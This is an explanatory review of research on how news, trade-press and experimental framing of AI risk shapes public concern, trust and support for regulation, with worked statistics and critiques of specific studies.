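# How media framing of AI risk changes the attitudes of the public and of managers

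## What is framing, and how do researchers measure its effect?

Media framing of AI risk is how journalists, authors and companies choose which dangers of artificial intelligence to present, whom or what to blame, and what to leave out. A newspaper may describe AI as a threat to jobs, a bestseller as a possible cause of human extinction, and a company's annual report as a source of lawsuits and data leaks. All three descriptions can be accurate. Researchers in communication, political science and psychology run experiments to find out whether such choices change what people believe and which policies they support. Most of these experiments recruit members of the public, and very few recruit managers, who decide how firms buy and use AI. Claims about managers are therefore supported by much less evidence.

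### Frames and omissions

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations and leaves others out. Much of the research starts from the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993). Under this definition, framing means selecting some parts of a situation and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, for instance by repeating them, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A text need not contain all four. Entman's example was American news during the cold war, which presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and US support for the other side as the remedy.

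A short AI story can do all of this. Suppose a columnist writes that chatbots give teenagers dangerous medical advice because firms rushed them to market, and that Congress should end this recklessness by requiring tests before release. Another columnist could describe the same problem but blame the shortage of family doctors, and the remedy would then have nothing to do with AI law.

Entman considered what a frame omits as important as what it includes. In the debate before the Gulf War, US political elites did not argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and the news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later. Readers were unlikely to favour an option the news did not mention. But he also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas to what they read. Researchers therefore cannot measure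 the effect of frightening headlines just by counting them.

### Emphasis and equivalence

Researchers use the word "framing" for two different things. Equivalence framing gives the same information in different words. Entman recounts a classic experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the cautious programme would "save" 200 people, 72% chose it. When 400 people would "die" under it, which is the same outcome, 22% did. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used equivalence framing for AI, telling some participants that 20% of an AI system's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct.

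Emphasis framing means stressing different facts or considerations about the same subject. For example, an article about AI that finds tumours early and one about AI that watches workers at their desks differ in content, not just wording. Nearly all media framing of AI risk is emphasis framing.

The usual explanation of emphasis effects comes from the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman. On their account an attitude is a weighted sum of the considerations a person has in mind:

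$$A = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is how favourable or unfavourable consideration $i$ is, and $w_i$ is the weight the person gives it. A message can raise a consideration's weight by making it easier to recall or seem more relevant. If a reader scores AI's medical benefits at +3 and its effect on jobs at −2, and weighs them equally, their attitude is +0.5. After an article about layoffs, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7, which lowers the attitude to −0.5. The reader has moved from mild support to mild opposition without learning anything new about either subject.

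Real articles usually also tell people things they did not know, which changes the values $v_i$ or adds a new term to the sum. An experiment with a full-length article about AI's dangers therefore measures the combined effect of reweighting and learning, and it needs further experimental conditions to separate the two. A large effect does not prove that readers are gullible, because some of them may have changed their minds for a good reason.

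### Six outcomes

"The article changed attitudes to AI" can mean at least six things. The questions below are invented, but they resemble those in real surveys.

| Outcome | A question that measures it |
|---|---|
| Concern | How worried are you about AI? |
| Perceived likelihood | How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years? |
| Trust | How much do you trust AI companies to test their products properly? |
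| Policy support | Do you support or oppose a law that requires safety tests before release? |
| Salience | Which three of these fifteen issues matter most to you? |
| Understanding | Which of these statements describes what the AI system in the article did? |

These attitudes do not always go together. Someone may think an AI catastrophe very unlikely and still worry about it a lot because the stakes are so high. Someone who distrusts AI companies may still oppose a law to regulate them because they also distrust the government. Questions about trust also need to specify who or what is being trusted, since a person may trust an AI system, the firm that sells it and the agency that regulates it to different degrees.

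Salience, or how important people think an issue is compared with others, is perhaps the easiest to overlook. A respondent can rate their concern about AI at 6 out of 7 and still rank AI twelfth among issues, below prices and health care. (Entman used the same word for the prominence of a piece of information in a text.) Media scholars have a separate theory about the importance people give an issue, called agenda setting, which holds that heavy coverage increases it, whatever the slant. Scheufele and Tewksbury wrote an essay comparing agenda setting with framing.

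Even careful researchers can combine two outcomes in one survey question. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) first asked people how likely they thought it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. The researchers then realised that the answers might reflect both a problem's likelihood and its impact, so they asked about each separately in their next experiment.

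Researchers seldom measure readers' understanding, which matters a good deal for stories about misalignment. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue the aims that its developers and users intend, by means they would accept. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that they did not intend. A reader can finish an article far more worried about misalignment but mistaken about how it comes about, perhaps believing that the system resents people, and researchers who ask only about worry will not detect the mistake.

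The few studies that measure understanding suggest that it does not always change in step with attitudes or behaviour. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people who saw how many patients would probably survive rated the risk as lower and less worrying than people who saw how many would probably die. They may also have understood the numbers less well, though that finding was exploratory. Vicente and Matute asked participants to estimate how often the AI system had been wrong. Those who had read nothing about its accuracy came closest to the true figure of 16.7%, with an average guess of 22.3%, but they also followed its bad advice most often.

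### A survey experiment, step by step

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give people different texts or questions so that they can attribute differences in the answers to what people were given. For example, they might randomly assign 500 of 1,000 adults to read an article about AI's dangers, while the other 500, the control group, read nothing about AI. With groups this large, random assignment makes them nearly alike in age, politics, earlier opinions and everything else, including traits the researchers didn't measure.

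Everyone then rates a law requiring safety tests, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The control group averages 4.8 and the readers average 5.1. The treatment effect is the difference between the two means, 0.3 points. Because it is an average, it doesn't show how much individual readers changed. Three readers in ten may have moved up by one point, or one in ten by three.

Because studies use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the standardised effect is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With an effect of 0.2, a randomly chosen reader of the article would show more support than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the article had no effect.

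The 95% confidence interval shows how much room chance leaves around the estimate. It depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the groups grow:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1.5^2}{500} + \frac{1.5^2}{500}} \approx 0.095$$

The 95% confidence interval is 0.3 ± 1.96 × 0.095, or about 0.11 to 0.49. It excludes zero, so the effect is "statistically significant" by the usual standard. With 100 people in each group, the same 0.3 would have an interval from −0.12 to 0.72, which is compatible with no effect and also with a fairly large one. A result that is "not significant" therefore doesn't show that there is no effect.

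Running many tests also makes false positives more likely. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the text had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. When the text has no effect, about one test in twenty will still meet that threshold by chance. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across three experiments, so even if none were true, they could expect three or four to meet it. They preregistered the hypotheses, filing them publicly before collecting the data, so that they could not choose afterwards which ones to report. They also adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. The adjustment raised the p-value of one effect, measured on a 10-point scale, from 0.04 to 0.25.

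The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. The invented experiment above has a p-value of about 0.0016. It would survive a correction for ten questions, where the threshold is 0.005, and fail one for 69, where it is about 0.0007. (Other methods are less severe.)

### Compared with what?

The meaning of a treatment effect depends on what the control group saw. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports experiments from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which all four tested messages raised people's intention to follow health guidelines compared with no message, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message. Reminding people helped, but the researchers detected little additional effect from the wording. Similarly, an AI experiment that compares a risk article with no article can't separate the effect of the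 framing from the effect of reading about AI at all. If it compares a risk article only with a benefits article, either one could have produced the difference.

A study must also compare two wordings directly before it can conclude that one works better. Vicente and Matute had 175 students classify images of fictitious tissue samples with the help of an AI system that was always wrong about one type of sample. During the assisted trials, students who had read that the AI was "20% wrong" misclassified 13% of those samples, compared with 20% for students who had read "80% correct" and 29% for students given no accuracy information. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy. But the only significant difference was between "20% wrong" and no information, in the second half of the assisted trials with that type of sample. The difference between the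 two wordings was far from significant. The experiment is therefore decent evidence for telling people about errors, but it gives little reason to think the choice of wording matters.

Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, also found that positive or negative wording had no significant effect on 750 people who used AI recommendations to choose job candidates. The participants came from an online panel and were acting as recruiters, so it is unclear whether managers and others who hire for a living would respond the same way.

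*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political issues and found that framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. The effects were small when participants saw competing frames, as people do in ordinary life, and effects on behaviour were negligible. In most experiments, people agree to read a single text and answer questions minutes later, so the results are probably closer to the most a text can do than to what it does in a normal week of news.

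### Weaker designs

In a before-and-after survey, researchers ask people the same questions before and after they see a message. This shows whether their answers changed but not why, because people may answer differently the second time just from having thought about the question or from guessing what the researcher hopes to hear. If weeks pass between the two rounds, other news can also affect the answers. Adding a control group that answers both times without seeing the message corrects for most of these problems and makes the design a strong one.

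Message tests ask people to compare or rate messages. In a common version, respondents see four or five messages at a time and must pick the most and the least convincing. They repeat this with different sets until the researchers can rank the whole list. Forcing a choice helps separate messages that everyone would otherwise rate "fairly convincing". But the ranking is only relative, so one message will come top even if none of them would change anyone's mind. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) drew on message testing with 1,063 respondents to argue that campaigners should talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs. A sample of that size can make a ranking precise, but researchers need a comparison group to find out whether the top message changes people's views.

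The evidence suggests that people's sense of which messages are convincing is a poor guide to which ones work. Before the COVID-19 experiments described above, participants rated several messages as more persuasive than a control message, but the ones chosen for the experiments did not reliably outperform the standard text. AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes a much larger test. Researchers measured the effects of political messages against a control group, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict them. Both groups did little better than random guessing. Predicting other people's reactions is a different task from reporting one's own, but it is what campaign staff do when they choose messages by instinct.

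People who rate a message highly often shift their views more than people who dislike it. This pattern describes differences between people, so even if it holds for every message on a list, the message with the best average rating can still produce the smallest average change.

In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen, and researchers plot the group's reaction second by second. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on sessions held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, and describes a case for AI safety guardrails that "works" with all of them. The method helps find the phrase at which one side's approval drops, but it records liking in the moment, from small groups. In any discussion that follows, one participant can lead the rest, as Entman noted of focus groups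 generally. Mitchell (2015), in *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*, examined the data that supporters cite for the reliability and validity of one widely used dial system.

Correlations in polls are the easiest evidence to find and to misread. If people who follow AI news closely are more worried about AI, the news may have worried them, worried people may seek out the news, or having a job exposed to AI may cause both. Pollsters can adjust for factors such as age, education and party, but only those they asked about. Polls with good samples do describe opinion well, including how many people are worried about AI and where they rank it among their other concerns.

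## How do popular and trade media present AI risk?

News coverage has linked AI more closely to danger since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. But in most counts, neutral or favourable articles still outnumber negative ones, and business and trade publications are more favourable than general news. These findings come from content analyses, in which researchers collect articles (a corpus), sort each one by fixed rules, by hand or with software, and count the results. Different rules can produce very different results from the same articles.

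### Caution by region

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares English-language news from North America, China, India and the Middle East. It covers 12,924 articles that 12 news organisations published between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 8,924 are about AI. The other 4,000, a thousand per region, turned up in the same search but are mainly about something else. Piper and Pearman used them to check how each region's press writes in general.

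Piper and Pearman asked two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to give the moral of each story in one sentence, whereas many earlier studies counted words or grouped articles by vocabulary. The models then reduced each moral to between one and three keywords, avoiding "technology" and "AI". An invented example is a story about a hospital that drops a diagnostic tool because it missed tumours in Black patients. Its moral might be "Test a new tool on everyone it will serve", and its keywords "fairness" and "responsibility". The researchers used 13 keywords, including risk, safety, privacy and trust, to identify a caution narrative, and 10, including progress, efficiency and growth, to identify an innovation narrative. A story could have both kinds of moral, or neither.

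This method can catch a lesson that an article implies but never states, though it is imprecise. In a sample of 100 articles, human checkers found 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, but the two models' keyword rankings overlapped only a little. The caution group is also so broad that it could easily include an article praising a bank for its secure and transparent AI system.

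North American stories more often had morals about skepticism, exploitation, greed and bias, and less often about development, prosperity or cooperation. The share of articles containing caution keywords was 15.1 percentage points higher in North America than elsewhere.

Part of that gap reflects the more negative tone of North American coverage in general. The models rated about 33% of North American AI articles as negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at 41%, compared with 15% to 25% elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for sentiment, the caution gap shrank to 5 points. The North American outlets still differed from the Chinese and Indian ones, but no longer detectably from the Middle Eastern ones.

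The adjustment is hard to interpret. A story about exploitation usually counts as negative because of its subject, so holding sentiment constant may remove some of the concern about AI that the researchers wanted to isolate. The sentiment questions printed in the paper's appendix are also about how the story represents AI, which is odd for an article on another subject. If the models rated the comparison articles on the same question, those ratings are weak evidence of general gloom. Piper and Pearman caution that the analysis doesn't establish causation.

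In the North American coverage, tone varied by industry. Stories involving politics were the most negative, and those about law, media and entertainment also leaned negative. Coverage of healthcare, semiconductors, retail and finance was more favorable. The same newspaper could therefore present AI as a threat in its politics pages and as useful in its business pages.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles, dated January 2022 to October 2024, from the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used GPT-4o to find the negative effects of AI that the articles reported, then sorted these by type. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common type overall, but Israeli and Indian outlets covered them much less than the others did. In the US, right-leaning outlets most often covered malicious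 use of AI, while left-leaning ones most often covered socioeconomic and environmental harms. The researchers' software could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so the sample tilts toward free news sites. It may therefore be less representative of what business readers see, since financial newspapers often charge for access.

Piper and Pearman's study covers only English-language news, so it misses most of what people in several of these regions read. Its sources for China are the *South China Morning Post*, which is based in Hong Kong, and *China Daily*, a state-owned paper aimed largely at foreigners. It includes no news in Chinese, Hindi or Arabic, and none of Canada's French-language press. Piper and Pearman warn against treating their results, which come from 12 outlets, as a full account of national attitudes.

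The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The study concluded that this coverage was more critical than people who complain about media hype tend to assume, so critical coverage is not limited to North America.

### Before and after ChatGPT

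Older coverage of AI was mostly business news and fairly positive. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of AI in the news, most of which found positive evaluations and an economic framing, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), three trained coders read 399 articles published in five US newspapers between 2009 and September 2018. Business and the economy was the main topic of 35% of the articles. About 53% mentioned a benefit of AI and 48% a risk. The articles were more specific about misuse, job losses and privacy than about any benefit, but they discussed threats to human existence only vaguely. Ethics appeared in 8% of articles in 2017 and 27% in 2018.

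Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to group 3,098 articles by shared vocabulary into 14 clusters, which they called frames. The articles came from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and the technology publications *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, and were dated January 2010 to May 2021. The words "car", "driving" and "autonomous" defined one cluster, and "patient", "cancer" and "hospital" another. Most of the clusters look more like topics than frames in Entman's sense. A cluster about hospitals can include both a story about a medical breakthrough and one about a misdiagnosis scandal, which suggest opposite judgements of AI.

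Their separate search for four "data risks" is more useful here. More than half of the articles mentioned biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and cyberwar, or false information. Where these risks came up depended on the subject. Biased data appeared in 69% of articles about governance, 30% of those about business and finance, and 11% of those about technology development. The tone grew more critical over the decade. (The four categories leave no room for human extinction, so the study can't show how often that came up.)

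Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. After the launch, media attention rose tenfold, AI became more closely associated with dangers and risks, and experts and political leaders became more central to the coverage.

It is hard to tell how negative AI news became, because two studies of overlapping periods give different pictures. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, sorted 671 UK headlines from January to May 2023 into themes. The largest theme, "impending danger", accounted for 37% of headlines, while 13% described something good that AI could do. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, rated 24,827 English-language articles from January 2018 to November 2023 and found 66% neutral and 28% positive, leaving about 6% negative.

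The difference probably reflects the studies' methods more than British pessimism. Headline writers want attention, and a calm article can have a frightening headline. Roe and Perkins's danger theme was also broad, covering both a warning that AI could put a quarter of jobs at risk and Elon Musk's fear of "annihilation". Xian and colleagues used a sentiment model trained on tweets, which may well rate a sober report about a serious danger as neutral. About one in eight of their articles also came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. Neither figure is a good measure of how negative AI news was in 2023.

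Xian and colleagues' breakdown by country is more informative, because grouping Canada and the US as "North America" can hide differences between them. Regulation and security was the largest topic in Canada (35% of articles) and the UK (31%), while business was the largest in the US.

### The business and trade press

The most detailed comparison of general and business newspapers is *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026). Three trained coders read 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. There is very little recent research on trade publications, which serve a single industry or profession. The clearest comparison of their coverage with general news is *Covering AI in Danish business* (2026), for which three journalists, Vestergaard, Lind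 and Scharnberg, coded the tone of 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies.

| Outlets | Study | Mostly favourable | Mostly unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal* | Vicsek and colleagues | 58% | 27% |
| *The New York Times* | Vicsek and colleagues | 38% | 43% |
| *The Washington Post* | Vicsek and colleagues | 29% | 50% |
| Danish trade media | Vestergaard and colleagues | 54% | 11% |
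| Danish national news media | Vestergaard and colleagues | 38% | 34% |

The American figures show whether an article gave more weight to AI's benefits or its drawbacks, while the Danish ones describe the tone of the headline and subheading, so the figures can be compared only within each study. Both show the same pattern as a Dutch study by Vergeer (2020), cited by Allaham and colleagues, which found business newspapers more favourable to AI than national ones. Nguyen and Hekman found the technology outlets *Wired* and *Gizmodo* slightly more positive than *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*, though the differences were small compared with the variation between articles.

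The three American papers also named different risks. The most common complaint across all three was that AI didn't work very well, which came up in 53% of articles. About a quarter raised power, regulation and oversight, and a quarter raised bias and inequality. Mass job losses appeared in just five of the 208 articles, and human extinction in only a few. *The Washington Post* wrote more about regulation and ethics, and *The New York Times* more about technical shortcomings. *The Wall Street Journal* mentioned most kinds of cost less often and stressed economic benefits, but some of its articles were mainly about companies exaggerating what their systems could do.

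An article's tone also correlated with whom the reporter quoted. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, 46% of those that also quoted other people, and 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The quotations may not have caused the tone, because a reporter planning a critical piece will call critics, and one covering a product launch will call the company. Some reporters supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in *The New York Times* still stressed costs, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*.

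Business people have long dominated these stories. They appeared in 65% of the articles that Chuan and colleagues studied, and scientists in 29%. Vicsek and colleagues found company sources in 155 of 208 articles and activists in eight. CARMA, a commercial media-monitoring firm, examined 12,000 articles from 2025. Chief executives were the most visible and most consistently positive commentators, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*.

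Vestergaard and colleagues had the impression that most quotes came from executives and enthusiastic experts, though they did not count sources. They did count topics, and found that company strategy and market position was the main subject of 39% of trade stories and 23% of stories in national media. Regulation, which included legal responsibility, compliance and data security, was the main subject of 6% of trade stories and 18% of national ones. Another 21% of national stories were about working life and employees.

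Some of the negative coverage was about firms not using enough AI. The coders rated a trade headline about "missed robot gains" in construction as negative, and 78% of the 27 articles about firms with little or no AI had a negative tone. A count of negative articles therefore includes warnings about using too little AI as well as warnings about AI itself.

The Danish study has weaknesses. In a first trial on ten articles, the three coders agreed about tone only a quarter of the time. They reduced the five ratings to three and agreed more often when they recoded the same articles, but they published no agreement figure for the full set. They also counted *Børsen*, a business daily, as national news, which may have narrowed the gap. Still, the difference between 11% and 34% is large, and inconsistent coding is unlikely to explain all of it.

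Other evidence on trade publications is older or narrower. *The inexorable rise of the robots* (2022) found that trade journals presented workplace machinery as inevitable because of problems with human employees, and as salvation for firms once people and machines worked together. In Entman's terms, the journals presented workers as the problem and machines as the remedy, whereas a newspaper story about robots taking jobs presents the machines as the problem.

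Some trade readers, however, do not buy machinery. Aufderheide's *Thirteen Ways of Looking at an Algorithm* (2024) examined how national news and professional trade publications covered generative AI in education and media production between November 2022 and October 2023. Many people in those fields are teachers, writers or performers whose own work is at stake, so the Danish pattern may not hold for them. Xian and colleagues found that "local and specialised" US outlets were more positive than national ones, but press-release services supplied 39% of the articles in that group, so the result is weak evidence about specialist journalism.

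None of these studies directly coded whether an article presented AI as a danger to society or to a firm. Chuan and colleagues came closest by separating effects on society from effects on individuals. The Danish topics suggest that general news more often treats AI as a matter for workers and lawmakers, while the trade press treats it as a business decision. Corporate-risk framing, such as the warnings about lawsuits and data leaks in company filings, would mostly fall under regulation. Only 6% of Danish trade stories were in that category, so their readers probably saw little about dangers to the firm either, except the risk of adopting AI too late.

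### What frame counts leave out about readers

Content analyses usually weight every article equally, regardless of how many people read it. They also can't show which readers stopped at the headline. Someone who skimmed British headlines in 2023 may have come away with a much darker view of AI than someone who read the articles.

People can also take different lessons from the same text. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), Wu and Piper treat finding a story's moral as an open-ended task and test whether language models reproduce the variety in people's interpretations. The moral that GPT-4o assigns to an article is one plausible reading, and a worried parent and a software salesman may each draw a different one. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) combines large-scale text analysis with interviews, which at least let people explain how they understand AI.

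Audiences don't seem to simply absorb the tone of the news. CARMA rated 57% of the 2025 coverage as positive and surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets. In most of those markets, the coverage expressed more excitement about AI than the public did, according to Middle East AI News. Readers may discount what chief executives tell them, or form their views from films, friends and their own use of chatbots. The size of the gap deserves little weight because CARMA sells media analysis and its measures of "excitement" may not be comparable between articles and people.

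Counting stories also cannot show whether the caution was justified. A newspaper that runs many alarming stories may be exaggerating, or it may be covering real failures that its rivals ignore. Telling these apart requires checking the stories against what the AI systems did.

In 2025, roughly one in 17 articles on AI in companies in Danish trade magazines was about regulation, compared with one in every five or six in Danish national news. None of these studies recorded what managers read, but many presumably read both.

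## Do articles about AI's dangers change concern, trust and support for regulation?

A single article about AI's dangers can make readers noticeably more pessimistic about AI within minutes, but it changes their support for regulation much less. Its effect on trust depends on whether researchers ask about trust in AI systems, the companies that build them, governments or science. The experiments tested members of the public, and none examined managers separately.

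### Two mock news articles

In May 2024 three researchers ran a survey experiment with about 3,000 American adults from a commercial online panel that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group of 1,330 people then went straight to the questions. Another 829 first read a 426-word mock news article headed "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", and 877 read a 405-word article that covered the same subjects in a bad light. Where the first article promised personalised teaching, the second warned that students might stop learning to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. Both also dealt with jobs, medical care and facial recognition. (The same researchers analysed the control group on its own in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025).)

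The main questions used scales from 1 to 7. Participants rated whether future advances in AI would be bad or good for jobs, health care, public safety, education and people's quality of life, and the researchers averaged the five answers. The risk article lowered this average by 0.80 points compared with the control group, and the benefits article raised it by 0.40.

Support for regulation changed much less. Readers of the risk article rated federal regulation of AI's further development 0.21 points more important than the control group did, while the benefits article had no detectable effect. The 0.21-point difference had a p-value of 0.008, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 and a standardised effect of about 0.12. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the risk article would rate regulation as more important than a randomly chosen member of the control group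 would about 53% of the time.

The larger figure needs some discounting because the article covered four of the five subjects in the impact question, and participants answered right after reading it. Someone who had just read that hospitals might rush out AI tools that misdiagnose patients had a fresh reason to give health care a low score, and may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The regulation question was a harder test because readers had to go from a list of problems to a particular remedy.

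Two other results are difficult to use because the published text gives the same numbers for different questions, one on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and one on whether people support its further development. For both, the benefits article raises the score by 0.24 points, the risk article lowers it by 0.67, and the p-values are the same. But responses to the two questions differed. Palm and colleagues report that, in the control group, use of tools like ChatGPT predicted support for development (a coefficient of 0.86) more strongly than it predicted the view that benefits outweigh risks (0.65). The matches could be a coincidence, but a copying mistake seems likelier, and both sets of results need to be checked against the supplementary tables before anyone relies on them.

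Another problem is that the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so the researchers kept equally hasty people in that group unless they failed a separate attention check. This difference undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. The control group was also more than 50% larger than either article group. If the researchers aimed for three equal groups, more than a third of the people assigned to an article are missing, but they may have planned a larger control group.

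The experiment is weak evidence that bad news about AI has twice the effect of good news. If the people who stayed were already 0.2 points more pessimistic about AI than the average participant, two articles with equal and opposite effects of 0.6 points would produce the reported −0.80 and +0.40. The 1.2-point gap between the two groups of readers is more reliable, because the 30-second rule applied to both.

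### Do longer texts work better?

An earlier experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), found much smaller effects. In March 2020, the researchers tested one-sentence frames on 1,936 American adults. One group read that "some say" AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that some say AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a control group read neither. The researchers measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by averaging answers to three questions, on developing AI, funding research on it and banning it.

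The control group averaged 2.50, people who read the hopeful sentence 2.59, and people who read the frightening one 2.41. The two groups of readers differed significantly from each other, by 0.17 standard deviations, but neither differed significantly from the control group. With nearly 500 people in each group, the 95% interval for the frightening sentence's effect runs from a fall of about 0.21 to a rise of about 0.03. The sentence may have had a small effect that the study was too small to confirm.

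Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures. Images of Skynet and a robot from the *Terminator* films, together with Ultron from the *Avengers* films, had no detectable effect on their own. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw those images with the frightening sentence, and highest (2.70) among people who saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants with the hopeful one. These were the extremes of 16 groups of about 120 people each, and chance alone would put such extremes about 0.3 apart. The statistical test for a combined effect of words and pictures was significant, so there probably is one, but it is smaller than the 0.48 gap suggests.

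Two Belgian experiments also found very little effect, though they tested reassurances about AI projects. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest described three government uses of AI to all participants: spotting potholes, predicting tax fraud, and following crowds through their mobile phones. Everyone also read that independent experts had questions about privacy and data security. Some participants then read reassurances, for example that lawyers would supervise the projects or that civil servants would check the computer's conclusions before any decision. These made almost no difference to people's trust in the projects or support for them. People who worried about privacy were consistently less trusting and less supportive, whatever they had read.

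Kleizen and colleagues found that existing attitudes predicted trust far better than information about a project did, but the comparison is uneven. Attitudes to privacy have had years to form and vary widely between people, while the information was a few reassuring sentences in a survey. The control group had also read about the risks, so the experiments cannot show how a warning affects people who haven't already seen one. They do suggest that a government will struggle to ease people's worries with a paragraph about safeguards.

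The mock articles seemed to have a much larger effect than the single sentences, but they were also far longer and combined arguments about several subjects, and the researchers had removed the people who skimmed them. Any of these differences could matter. The mock-article experiment can't separate them because every reader of the risk article was given all the arguments at once.

In a later experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave Americans a text of roughly 140 words only about AI's effect on the environment. The negative text compared AI's possible electricity use with that of countries such as Ireland and the Netherlands. The positive text described how AI could cut energy use in buildings. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group rated AI's environmental impact at 8.5 on average, or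 slightly positive. The negative text lowered the average rating by 29.4 points, and the positive text raised it by 20.5.

So a short text on a single subject can change beliefs considerably. But support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by only 5.4 points after the negative text. The table shows the effects in both experiments as a percentage of each scale's full range.

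| Text | Expected impact of AI | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mock article on AI's risks | −13% | +3.5% |
| Mock article on AI's benefits | +7% | No detectable change |
| Brodeur and colleagues: AI's energy use | −15% | +3% |
| Brodeur and colleagues: energy savings from AI | +10% | −2% (not significant) |

In both experiments, the negative text changed beliefs roughly four or five times as much as it changed support for regulation. The experiments used different scales and questions, so the match between their results is partly luck.

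This also makes the 2020 result less puzzling. Bingaman and colleagues asked only whether people supported developing, funding or banning AI, and the frightening sentence lowered support by about 2% of the scale. The much longer texts changed support for regulation by a similar amount. If the study had asked whether AI would be good or bad for people's lives, even a single sentence might have had a clearer effect. The main evidence against this reading is the 0.67-point fall in support for developing AI after the mock risk article, which would be 11% of the scale, but that is one of the duplicated figures.

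Concrete facts probably helped as well. Readers learn little from "Some say that artificial intelligence brings many dangers", while a comparison with Ireland's electricity consumption is new information to most people. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, people who read any of the texts rated themselves about 4 to 5 points less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did. The texts may have shown them how much they didn't know. If so, some of the change in beliefs came from learning, and not only from a change in which considerations came to mind.

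Readers of the negative version understood its argument but accepted only part of it. When asked what the text claimed, they placed its position below −70, while their own average belief was about −21.

### Does it matter who delivers the warning?

Brodeur and colleagues varied the source as well as the content. Half of each text's readers saw its claims attributed to a scientist or a scientific study, and the other half to a news article. The source made a detectable difference to only one of the many outcomes, preference for an AI-enabled fridge over an ordinary one. With so many outcomes tested, chance alone would produce about one such result.

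However, the manipulation was mild. The researchers changed only a few words and a link and kept every fact the same, and the news version was clearly a report of research. The result suggests that people do not much care whether an electricity estimate comes from a scientist or from a newspaper reporting it. It does not show how they would react to the same estimate from an AI company, an environmental campaign or a politician they dislike.

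The study handled careless participants more fairly than the 30-second rule. It dropped the fastest 5% or so within each group, including the control group, and then anyone who could not name the study's two topics. That left 2,142 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific.

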